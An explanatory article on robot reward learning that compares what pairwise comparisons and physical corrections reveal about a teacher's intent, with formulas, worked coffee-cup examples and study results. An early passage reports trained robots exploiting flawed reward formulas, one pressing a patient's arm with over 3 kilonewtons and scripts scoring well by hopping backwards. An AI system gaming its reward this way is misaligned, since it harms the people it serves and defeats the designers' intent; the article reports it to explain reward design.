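# Human Comparisons and Human Corrections in Robot Learning: What Each Conveys About Intent

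## Two ways of telling a robot what is wanted

In reward learning, a branch of robotics and machine learning, a robot infers what a person wants from how the person reacts to its behaviour. The person, called the *teacher*, can watch recordings of two motions and say which is better, or can step in while the robot is moving and change what it does. Both reactions give evidence about an intention that the teacher never states in full.

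A robot arm might carry a full cup of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop, and reach its goal, yet leave the person sitting next to it unhappy with how it got there. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with an arm on tasks much like this one in *Physical Interaction as Communication*.

### Why designers do not simply write it down

A designer could try to state the intention in advance, as a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, and let an algorithm search for behaviour with a high score. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, say this work is still largely restricted to experts. Even experts work by trial and error, and their formulas still rank behaviours differently than people do.

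The gap between a robot's score and the behavior people want can be wide. In the experiments of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote scoring formulas, trained simulated robots on them and revised the formulas based on the results. One robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own formula, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark formulas for a humanoid's walking and crawling could also reward the wrong behavior. Few people would mistake hopping along facing backwards for walking, but scripts that made the robot do this, or rock in place, earned scores comparable to those of the best trained robots. Of 67 trained robots, nine got more than 75% of the available score, and all nine were judged unnatural, though by only two raters, both authors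 of the paper.

Even a flawless designer would have to guess what the user wants. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a household robot that must learn, in a new home, where its owners keep things and which behaviours they want it to avoid. Losey and colleagues add that what a user wants can change from task to task and from day to day. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) also assumes that designers make mistakes, and recommends that the robot treat even a hand-written formula as a proxy from which to infer the true one.

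### Reward functions as a stand-in for intent

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions a robot goes through: the position of every joint at each instant, and what the motors did next. A *segment* is a part of one. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the robot chooses its actions. *Features* are measurable properties of a trajectory, such as the cup's distance from the laptop, and each feature has a *weight* that expresses how much the teacher cares about it. A *reward function* condenses all this into one score per trajectory. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the common linear form:

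$$R_w(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + \dots + w_k\Phi_k(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $\Phi(\xi)$ is the list of its $k$ feature values, each summed over its states, and $w$ is the list of weights.

A weighted sum can represent complicated rewards because its features can be complicated. For example, distance from the laptop could count only within twenty centimetres. Shi and Knox give this flexibility as one reason for keeping to linear rewards, along with ease of computation. They also point out that only the direction of the weight vector matters, since multiplying every weight by ten leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged.

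A robot that learns a reward function can apply it in situations where the teacher gave no feedback, which is an advantage over storing the motion the teacher liked and repeating it. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person pulls the robot's arm closer to one table. The robot changes its reward weights in response, then uses the same weights to plan the arm's path past a second table, so the arm moves closer to that one too.

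Condensing a person's wishes into a reward function loses something, however. The idea that all goals amount to maximising a sum of numerical rewards is called the reward hypothesis, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting it means assuming any two outcomes can be compared on a single scale. A teacher who cares about the laptop and about an elderly relative's dignity may have no way to weigh one against the other. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the present situation and not on the history behind it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the example of keeping a promise, which such functions cannot easily express without carefully engineered features. A score over whole trajectories could in principle avoid this limit,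 but the linear form above has the same problem because it adds up its features state by state. Metz and colleagues note that where people judge by taste, and not always consistently, a true reward function may not exist at all.

These losses are tolerable for a cup and a laptop. People's complaints about the arm mostly concern distances, speeds and angles.

### Comparisons, interventions and corrections

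A *comparison* is a label that records which of two trajectories the teacher prefers. The teacher has to watch both but doesn't need to know how to operate the robot. In a *demonstration*, the teacher performs the whole task, for example by guiding the robot's limp arm from start to finish.

An *intervention* is any interruption of the robot while it is running. If the teacher only stops the robot, the intervention is an *emergency stop*. If the teacher then supplies a different behaviour, that behaviour is a *correction*. It is a *physical correction* when the teacher pushes or guides the robot's body, and a *takeover* when the teacher steers the robot through a controller and later hands control back.

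Many researchers use "correction" to mean the interruption and the new behaviour together. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), for example, defines correction feedback as a person intervening during the task to modify the ongoing motion. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, separate the two. In their set-up, the person pauses the robot and then provides a new trajectory from the state in which it stopped, so when and how the person acted are separate pieces of evidence. They assume only that the correction is better than the motion it replaced. Someone who pulls a tilting cup away from a keyboard has shown an acceptable way to protect the keyboard, but the cup's path may be far from ideal.

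A teacher might pause the arm, watch a replay of the last few seconds, and then pick one of two alternatives on a screen. The pause is an intervention because it interrupts a running robot, and the choice that follows is a comparison. The episode contains no correction, because the system composed both trajectories and the teacher supplied no motion. It would contain one if the teacher redrew the path by hand.

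The useful test for telling a comparison from a correction is whether the system or the teacher composes the alternative. Timing is a poor guide, because either can happen during a run or after it. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), the robot makes a comparison query in the middle of a task, asking the person which of two actions they prefer. In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (2018), people make a correction after watching the entire trajectory, by moving one point on it.

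### Where the two lines of research came from

Learning from comparisons has its roots in psychology and statistics. Thurstone published a law of comparative judgment in 1927, and Bradley and Terry published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. By 2017 Christiano and colleagues were fitting neural-network reward functions to people's choices between pairs of trajectories. This technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became the standard way to align large AI models with human preferences, as Bıyık recounts in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*. Learning from corrections has its roots in control engineering, which long treated a push on a robot as a disturbance. Under impedance control, which Hogan proposed in 1985, the arm yields to the hand like a spring and returns to its planned path as soon as the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley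 and Dragan proposed in 2017 that the push is information about what the robot should have been doing, and the 2021 article by Losey and colleagues develops that work. Both lines of research draw on inverse optimal control, a method for inferring an objective from optimal behaviour that Kalman introduced in 1964 and Ng and Russell brought into AI in 2000.

### One model for both

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use one formula for both kinds of feedback and several others. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice the teacher makes from a set of options, and assume that the teacher tends to choose well.

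The model needs two ingredients. One is the *choice set* $\mathcal{C}$, the options the teacher is assumed to have chosen from. The other is a mapping $\psi$, which Jeon and colleagues call a grounding function, from each option to a trajectory. The mapping is necessary because a reward function scores only trajectories, and much human feedback is something else. The sentence "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own, but the trajectories that stay off the water do. For the feedback types defined above, the ingredients are these:

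| Feedback | Options open to the teacher | Trajectory that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The one the teacher picks |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the teacher could have performed | The one the teacher performs |
| Physical correction | Every push the teacher could have given at that moment | The planned path, bent smoothly by the push |
| Emergency stop | Halting the robot, or doing nothing | The path up to the halt and then standing still, or the whole planned path |

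The probability that a teacher with reward function $r$ picks option $c$ is then

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

$\beta$ is the *rationality coefficient*. When $\beta$ is zero, the teacher picks at random, and as it grows without limit, the probability that the teacher picks the best option approaches one. If one option scores a point more than another, the teacher is $e^\beta$ times as likely to choose it, which is about 2.7 times when $\beta$ is 1 and about 20 times when $\beta$ is 3. Since $\beta$ multiplies the reward, doubling all the reward weights and halving $\beta$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The robot therefore cannot tell a careful teacher with weak preferences from a careless teacher with strong ones by their choices alone.

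The exponential form is convenient, and Jeon and colleagues also justify it by deriving it for a teacher whose choices are, on average, within some fixed distance of the best option. Of all the choice patterns that fit this description, the formula gives the one that otherwise assumes the least about the teacher. The more the teacher tolerates second-best options, the lower $\beta$ is.

The robot learns by using this formula to infer the reward function from the teacher's choice. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies each by the probability that a teacher with that reward function would have made the observed choice, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. It can repeat this for each further piece of feedback, as long as the pieces are independent of one another given the reward function. If the robot assumes an infallible teacher, it rules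 out every reward function under which another option would have scored higher. The remaining reward functions form the *feasible region*. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still builds on this model and, in the infallible-teacher limit, reduces demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections to statements that one trajectory is worth at least as much as another.

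Clicking on the better of two videos and pushing a robot arm's elbow therefore both revise the probabilities assigned to the same reward functions. A researcher can measure how far each one narrowed the possibilities and compare the results. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the robot could use such measurements to decide which kind of feedback to request next.

These figures depend on the choice set, however. In a comparison the options are on the screen, but the choice set for a push is a guess about what else the teacher might have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences about the reward, and they concede that some kinds of feedback will not fit the model.

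A poorly chosen $\beta$ can also cause errors. Researchers have often set it to 1 or another fixed number for every type of feedback, even though performing a task well through a robot is usually harder than recognising the better of two performances. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave people a known reward function to act on, observed how reliably they followed it, and fitted a separate $\beta$ to each type of feedback. This improved estimates of the reward, both in simulation and with real users. Overestimating $\beta$ did much more harm than underestimating it, because a robot that treats a slip as a deliberate choice nearly rules out the true reward function. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when no good estimate is available.

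### The cup, the laptop and two missing bits

Suppose the teacher beside the arm has exactly one complaint: the cup passes too near the laptop, it travels too high above the desk, its path is too roundabout, or the arm moves too fast for a full cup. Each complaint corresponds to a feature (distance from the laptop, height, path length, speed) that the robot's current reward function weights too little. The robot has no information favouring any of the four, so each has a probability of one quarter.

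A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Such an answer halves the possibilities. Going from four complaints to one takes two halvings, so the robot lacks two bits. The general measure of uncertainty, for possibilities with probabilities $p_i$, is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which comes to 2 for four equal chances. It also covers news that does not split the possibilities evenly. If the robot learns only that speed is not the trouble, three complaints remain, with $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of uncertainty between them, and the news was worth about 0.42 of a bit.

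The example is simpler than real tasks. Two of its complaints come from experiments by Losey and colleagues. In one task, a robot arm carried a cup over a laptop, and in another it held the cup too high. In a later task, the cup was both too high and at the wrong angle, so participants had two complaints at once. Real weights also vary by degree, and a robot would need more than two bits to learn how much delay a given distance is worth.

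All four complaints concern the arm's own motion. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that no movement of the robot can express a wish about the relation between objects, such as keeping the cup away from the laptop wherever the two are. They let people move the objects instead. Even when a complaint is about motion, the features seldom change one at a time. Ngui and colleagues observe that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture. In the example, a path that stays farther from the laptop is also likely to be less direct.

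## What one comparison between two trajectories conveys

One way to recover the two missing bits is to show the teacher two paths for the cup and ask which is better. The answer is a single label, and the choice model gives an exact limit on what the robot can learn from it.

### The Bradley-Terry model

When the teacher chooses between just two trajectories, $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$, the formula of Jeon and colleagues has only two terms in its denominator:

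$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_A)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_A)} + e^{\beta r(\xi_B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(\xi_A) - r(\xi_B))}}$$

The second form follows from dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{\beta r(\xi_A)}$. This is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the choice probability depends on the two rewards only through their difference. With $\beta = 1$, the teacher picks the better trajectory 73% of the time if its reward is 1 higher, and 90% of the time if its reward is 2.2 higher.

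When the reward is linear, the difference in reward is $w \cdot (\Phi(\xi_A) - \Phi(\xi_B))$, and an infallible teacher picks A whenever it is positive. Each possible list of weights is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The points where the difference is zero form a flat surface (a line for two features, a plane for three). This surface passes through the origin because a teacher who gave every feature zero weight would be indifferent between any two trajectories. All the weights that agree with the teacher's answer lie on one side of the surface, so the robot can discard those on the other side.

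Suppose path A clears the laptop by 10 centimetres more than path B but is 30 centimetres longer. A teacher who picks A must value a centimetre of clearance at least three times as much as a centimetre of path. If the same teacher then refuses to go 50 centimetres further for another 10 centimetres of clearance, the ratio is at most five. Together, the two answers reduce the feasible region to a wedge with its tip at the origin. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes learning from choices as the intersection of one half-space per answer.

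If the teacher can make mistakes, an answer lowers the probability of the reward weights inconsistent with it but doesn't rule any of them out. These weights lose more probability the further they lie from the boundary where the two trajectories score equally.

### At most one bit

Let $q$ be the teacher's answer and $w$ the unknown weights. The information in the answer is the amount by which the robot expects its uncertainty about $w$ to fall. A standard identity allows the same quantity to be computed from the answer's side:

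$$I(w;q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(w \mid q)\big] = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w)\big]$$

The last term is an average of entropies, so it cannot be negative, and the information is at most $H(q)$. An answer with two possible values has an entropy of at most one bit, which it reaches when both are equally likely. So one comparison conveys at most one bit, however long the trajectories are and however many features they differ in. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) identifies this limit as the drawback of comparisons, which otherwise avoid many of the problems of demonstrations.

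The ceiling applies to the average over both answers, so a single unlikely answer can exceed it. If path A remedies only the laptop complaint and path B remedies the other three, the teacher picks A with probability one quarter, and that answer conveys two bits because it identifies the complaint. Picking B conveys only 0.42 bits, so the average is 0.81 bits.

A comparison conveys more when it splits the four complaints evenly. Suppose path A is low and far from the laptop but roundabout and fast, while path B is direct and slow but high and close to the laptop. A teacher with the laptop or height complaint prefers A, and a teacher with either of the other two prefers B. If the teacher never errs, the answer narrows the four complaints to two and conveys exactly one bit. If the teacher answers correctly 90% of the time, the answer has an entropy of $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx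 0.47$ bits even when the complaint is known, so the robot gains only about 0.53 bits. After the answer "A", the laptop and height complaints have a probability of 45% each and the other two have 5% each.

Two perfect answers would identify the complaint. If the answers are each 90% accurate and the questions split the complaints in different ways, the most likely complaint has a probability of 81%. At 75% accuracy, an answer conveys less than a fifth of a bit of information.

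### What the label leaves out

The teacher who picked A in the even split might have been thinking of the laptop or of the height, and the label is the same either way. A second question that pairs a low path near the laptop with a high path far from it can separate the two reasons. The teacher then has to watch another pair, and the robot has to work out which pair to show.

The label also omits the size of the difference. One teacher may prefer A only slightly, while another picks it because path B would knock the laptop off the desk. In the Bradley-Terry model, repeated answers reveal the size, since a teacher who picks A 73 times out of 100 values it about one point more than B. But few people would answer the same question 100 times, and those who did would remember their earlier answers.

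Wilde and colleagues propose replacing the plain choice with *scale feedback*, in which the teacher moves a slider towards the preferred trajectory, further for a stronger preference. Moving the slider all the way to one end constrains the reward weights more tightly than a plain choice, because the difference in reward must exceed some threshold. Any position in between gives an equation, which without noise confines the weights to a surface rather than the half-space left by a plain choice. Their slider had 21 positions, so one answer can convey at most $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits, compared with one bit for a plain choice.

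Real sliders fall well short of that. On a scale from −1 to 1, Wilde and colleagues had to assume errors with a standard deviation of 0.35, or three to four notches. In two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, participants taught a Fetch robot how to serve a drink. After ten questions, the rewards learned from sliders predicted further answers better than those learned from choices among "A", "B" and "About Equal". However, the further answers in the main test were also slider positions, and participants did not rate the robot motions learned from sliders significantly higher. They found the slider harder to use than the three choices and no more expressive.

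A label also does not record whether either trajectory was acceptable. If both paths pass over the laptop, the teacher can only pick one or answer "About Equal", which could mean that both are good or both are bad. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) combines comparisons with ordinal feedback, in which the teacher also grades a trajectory on an ordered scale. Grading each path "bad" would show that both fail. But the teacher must then apply the same standard to every trajectory, which a comparison does not require.

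Finally, the teacher can only choose between the trajectories shown. If both pass in front of the laptop, the teacher cannot indicate that the cup should go behind it. The learned weights may still lead the robot to a path behind the laptop, but only if some feature distinguishes that path. Showing more trajectories at a time helps. Picking the best of four can convey up to two bits, and ranking all four up to $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$, but the teacher has to watch twice as many motions and remember them all.

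### Choosing questions by information gain

Which pair to show matters as much as how the teacher answers. Bıyık and colleagues have the robot pick the question $Q$ with the highest expected information gain, given its current belief $b$ about the weights:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q \; H(q \mid Q, b) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(q \mid w, Q)\big]$$

This is the identity from the proof above. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the teacher will answer. The second is the teacher's own uncertainty, or how unpredictable the answer would be to someone who already knew the weights. The robot cannot predict the answer to a good question, but the teacher can give it with confidence.

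Their example is a self-driving car that must learn how fast to merge, when any speed from 20 to 30 miles per hour is equally likely to be the passenger's favourite. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better divides the range in half, so a perfect teacher's answer would convey one bit, but a human passenger cannot feel the difference. If each mile per hour away from the favourite speed lowers the reward by one point, and $\beta$ is 1, the passenger picks the better speed only 55% of the time, and the answer conveys about 0.007 bits. Asking about 20 against 30 divides the range at the same place but conveys about 0.76 bits, because most passengers have a clear preference between those speeds.

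An earlier method, *volume removal*, scores questions only by how evenly the robot expects the answers to split. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical trajectories is one of its best possible questions, because both answers are equally likely, even though neither conveys anything. The same pair has an information gain of zero, the lowest possible value. A robot that maximizes information gain therefore needs no extra rule to avoid questions that people cannot answer, provided its model of the teacher is roughly right. If it assumes too high a $\beta$, it will overestimate what people can tell apart.

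The robot can also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. Someone still has to decide how many bits justify a minute of the teacher's time. The robot chooses each question as if it were the last, because planning a whole sequence of questions is intractable.

Comparisons also try the teacher's patience, and *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric explanation. The robot is least sure which option the teacher will prefer when all the options score the same under its current estimate of the weights, which means that they differ only in directions perpendicular to that estimate. As the estimate approaches the teacher's true weights, the options become perpendicular to those too, and under a linear reward they then score close to zero. The teacher keeps seeing mediocre motions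 and no progress, even though the robot's estimate is improving.

CMA-ES-IG builds on an evolutionary search method called CMA-ES, which draws candidate motions at random around a current best guess. The teacher ranks them, and the guess moves towards the highest-ranked ones. The motions improve over time, but many of them look alike. CMA-ES-IG therefore draws a larger batch, sorts it into as many clusters as there are options to show, and presents the centre of each cluster, so that the options are promising and easy to tell apart.

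Dennler and colleagues compared the methods on 100 simulated users, each of whom ranked four trajectories 30 times. They measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between learned and true weights, where 1 is perfect, and averaged it over the session:

| Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

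CMA-ES-IG showed better motions at every size. It also took about 5 milliseconds to compose a question with 32 features, while information gain took more than 6 seconds. With few features, though, pure information gain still learned the weights more accurately, and it did so again in four simulated robot tasks with four features each. Dennler and colleagues conclude that CMA-ES-IG came within 0.03 of the other methods on all four tasks, but in their results the gap on the voice-design task is 0.05. Non-experts preferred CMA-ES-IG when they taught a real arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to gesture.

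Information gain is therefore the better choice for the four complaints about the cup. Its advantage disappears in richer tasks, where the teacher's willingness to keep answering also matters more.

### Which moment decided it

A teacher may reject a twenty-second trajectory because the cup tilted for one second. The label applies to the whole trajectory, so the robot has to work out which part caused the rejection, a problem known as credit assignment. Comparing shorter segments, such as two-second clips, makes this easier because the robot has less motion to search for the cause.

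But a short clip can end before the consequences of what it shows. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car driving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the first has the higher sum of rewards, but most people would prefer the second.

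Nearly all earlier work assumed that people judge a segment by its summed reward, also called its *partial return*. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge it by its *regret*, or how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that can still be collected from state $s$. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

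Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its goal and loses one point per step, so $V^*$ is −5 at the start. If it drives two steps towards the goal, it collects −2 and ends where $V^*$ is −3, for a regret of zero. If it drives two steps away, it also collects −2 but ends where $V^*$ is −7, for a regret of 4. The summed-reward model gives the two segments equal probability of being preferred. The regret model replaces reward with negative regret in the Bradley-Terry formula.

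Knox and colleagues tested both models on a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. They first taught participants the rewards as sums of money, then asked them to compare short segments, and kept 1,812 answers from 50 people. The regret model had an average prediction error of 0.57 and the summed-reward model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. When the summed rewards were equal, people still tended to prefer segments that ended in a better position than they started from.

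Both scores are closer to guessing than to certainty. For a robot that starts at fifty-fifty, an average answer held slightly under 0.2 bits of evidence for the true reward under the regret model and about 0.1 bits under the summed-reward model. Part of the shortfall from one bit comes from "no preference" answers, which no model can predict better than chance on this scale. The segment pairs were also not chosen for information gain. Still, both figures are low given that the people answering knew exactly what they were supposed to want.

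The choice of model mattered most when labels were scarce, where the regret model more often led to near-optimal driving. With many labels, both models always led to near-optimal driving, but only after Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model led to worse driving than acting at random.

The regret model also has drawbacks. It assumes that the teacher can recognise the best behaviour from any state, which is doubtful for a novice watching a robot arm. The robot also has to estimate the best achievable reward under every reward function it considers. When luck affects the outcome, the model assumes that the teacher judges only the decisions, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

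Other models assume less about what the teacher knows. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) suggests that people add up the reward in the segment and then add their own estimate of how good the final state is. That estimate can be wrong. A teacher may reject a clip that ends with the cup above the keyboard because they expect the arm to tip it. The label then reflects a prediction as well as a preference, and a robot that treats it only as a preference would misinterpret it. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between summed reward and regret, which partly accounts for what happens after the segment but does not assume that the teacher fully knows how the world responds to each action.

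*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the two models agree on whole trajectories if both start in the same state and run until the task is over, and if actions have deterministic outcomes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has its simulated teachers compare whole trajectories for a similar reason, and accepts that this makes credit assignment harder. A designer who uses short clips therefore knows roughly when something went wrong but not what standard the teacher applied, while one who uses whole trajectories has the reverse problem.

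### What labellers miss

All these models assume that the teacher has seen everything relevant in the trajectories. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos each of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin, and then to explain their decisions while watching a recording of the session. One participant had missed the can striking the table. Others wanted to consider contact force or power use, which video doesn't show. One penalised any motion that knocked a can over, but changed priorities partway through after seeing the robot pick up a fallen can. Another called the work "incredibly tedious", although the average session took only 15 minutes.

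Lyu and colleagues then built a labelling system that marks key moments such as collisions, shows how unusual a trajectory's features are, and starts with pairs that cover a wide variety of motions. It also repeats some pairs and shows people whether their answers matched. In a second study, 42 people each labelled 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. Half used the new system, and half watched two plain videos side by side. People who watched plain videos gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79% of the time, compared with 89% for those who used the new system.

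If each answer is an independent attempt to report a fixed preference, the 79% agreement for plain videos corresponds to about 88% accuracy, and the 89% agreement for the new system to about 94%. By the earlier calculation, a label on an evenly split question would then carry about 0.47 bits with plain videos and 0.68 bits with the new system. But people also took 39% longer with the new system, so the information per minute hardly changed. The new system's benefits are that fewer labels are wrong and that participants reported less boredom.

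However, consistency is only a rough guide to accuracy, because someone who overlooks the same collision twice gives the same wrong answer both times. People also seem to be poor judges of their own attention. The two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they felt or in how many details they thought they had missed.

The system may also shape what people want. Highlighting a trajectory's most unusual feature encourages the labeller to care about it. The label may then reflect a feature the person had missed, or one they would never otherwise have minded.

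### Changing the teacher to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues try to change how people answer so that their answers fit a given preference model, rather than looking for a model that fits the answers, as researchers usually do. They use grid games like the delivery task.

In one experiment they displayed each segment's summed reward or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the reward function in advance, but it shows how much people's preferences can be influenced. In another they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, then collected comparisons in the same game or a new one. The mildest intervention changed only the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate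 outcomes to encourage judgement by summed reward, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage judgement by regret.

| What changed | Target model | Did answers move towards the model? | Did the robot learn better behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on display | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Number on display | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | Yes | No, worse |
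| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Wording of the question | Summed reward | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Wording of the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

The display experiment had about 40 people in each condition, but the others had only nine or ten. The last column is based on reading performance curves, without a statistical test. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that training on regret did not carry over to the new game because the calculations tired people. The group trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating than the group trained on summed reward. Untrained people also already followed the regret model fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. In a further test, which used a game with random teleports, a question written to encourage one model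 moved people significantly towards a different one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues maintain that they change only how people express a reward function, not the reward function itself. There is a good case for this, because "Which do you prefer?" is ambiguous when one clip has the better outcome and the other the better decisions. A teacher who has to guess what the question means will sometimes choose a different meaning from the one the robot is programmed to use. Settling the meaning beforehand is much like agreeing on units before taking a measurement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also liken collecting preferences to designing a survey, where people expect the wording to affect the answers.

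Their experiments cannot show that the claim holds outside the laboratory. Participants had just learned a reward function that gave each event a fixed number of points, so they had a definite intention to preserve. Someone deciding how a robot should carry coffee has no such point values. The labellers in the study by Lyu and colleagues were still forming their criteria while they compared videos, so a question about immediate outcomes could change what they came to want.

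Closer agreement with the model is a poor measure of success. Training people to judge by summed reward in the same game made their answers fit that model better, but the robot that learned from those answers drove worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the summed-reward model, which can leave the right behaviour undetermined. A better test is whether the resulting behaviour is what the teacher wanted. The experimenter can calculate that in a grid game, but in a kitchen someone has to ask the teacher, preferably using a question the training did not cover.

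Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different instructions. A robot would learn from answers about outcomes that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and from answers about decisions that it shouldn't buy the ticket. Asking a teacher both questions about the same pair of clips would raise the most information that pair could convey to two bits, and the teacher would have to give a second answer but not watch the clips again.

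## What one correction conveys

A teacher can push the robot's arm to move the cup away from the laptop, without waiting for the robot to show a pair of paths that singles the laptop out. With one push, the teacher can identify the problem directly and supply both missing bits. A push is harder to interpret than a label, though, because a reward function scores whole trajectories, while a push lasts only a moment and moves the arm at one place.

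### From a push to a corrected path

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, have the robot work out which path the teacher would have preferred to the planned one. The push shifts the arm at one instant, and the robot bends the rest of the planned path $\xi_R$ to match:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$$

$U_H$ contains the push at the instant it happened and zeros at every other instant. The number $\mu$ sets how far a push of a given strength moves the path, and the matrix $A$ ties each point of the path to its neighbours. Without those ties, only the pushed point would move. Suppose the ties penalise any change the correction makes to the arm's velocity, and the path has five points between fixed ends. If the teacher pushes the middle point 6 centimetres away from the laptop, the five points move by 2, 4, 6, 4 and 2 centimetres.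 Bajcsy and colleagues used ties that penalise changes to the arm's acceleration, which round off the peak in the middle.

A push leaves the start and end of the path where they were, so it cannot indicate that the cup should go somewhere else. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug. The robot learns much the same about the rug from a correction as from a full demonstration, but it learns nothing about the goal, since every corrected path ends in the same place.

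The robot then treats $\xi_H$ as the teacher's choice from all the paths that other pushes would have produced:

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, w) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot\Phi(\xi_H)\,-\,\lambda\|\xi_H-\xi_R\|^2}}{\int e^{\,w\cdot\Phi(\xi)\,-\,\lambda\|\xi-\xi_R\|^2}\,d\xi}$$

This is the earlier choice model with $\beta$ set to 1 and an added penalty for effort, which makes large pushes less likely. $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A small push is therefore only weak evidence that the teacher wanted a small change, because the teacher may have stopped when pushing became hard work.

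### The weight update

The integral runs over every path the teacher could have produced, which is too much to compute while someone is pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate it around the planned path, so that the probability depends on how much more reward the corrected path earns than the planned one. They also assume that the true weights are probably close to the robot's current estimate $\hat w$. The most probable weights are then

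$$\hat w^{\,t+1} = \hat w^{\,t} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If a feature has a higher value on the corrected path than on the planned one, its weight goes up. For example, let $\alpha$ be 0.1, and let a push add 3 units of clearance from the laptop and 1 unit of path length. The weight on clearance rises by 0.3. The weight on length, which might have been −0.5, rises to −0.4, so the robot now believes that the teacher minds detours a little less. That is a fair conclusion, since the teacher did accept a longer path.

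The robot replans with the new weights and repeats the process for as long as the teacher keeps pushing. It plans each new path from the original start rather than from the arm's current position. Losey and colleagues explain that the arm would otherwise offer no resistance, and the teacher could not feel where the robot planned to go.

They also simulated a robot that bends its path in response to each push but doesn't update its weights. Each push fixed only part of the path, and the simulated person had to keep pushing. After four corrections, the robot that updated its weights avoided the laptop without help.

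Ten people then tried the method on a real arm in three cup-carrying tasks. They used significantly less force and spent less time in contact with the learning arm than with an arm that gives way when pushed and then returns to its plan. The learning arm's motion also came closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, people rated how well it understood what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other arm. They did not find the learning arm any more predictable. One person remarked that after a hard enough push it would "fall into another mode" and behave correctly.

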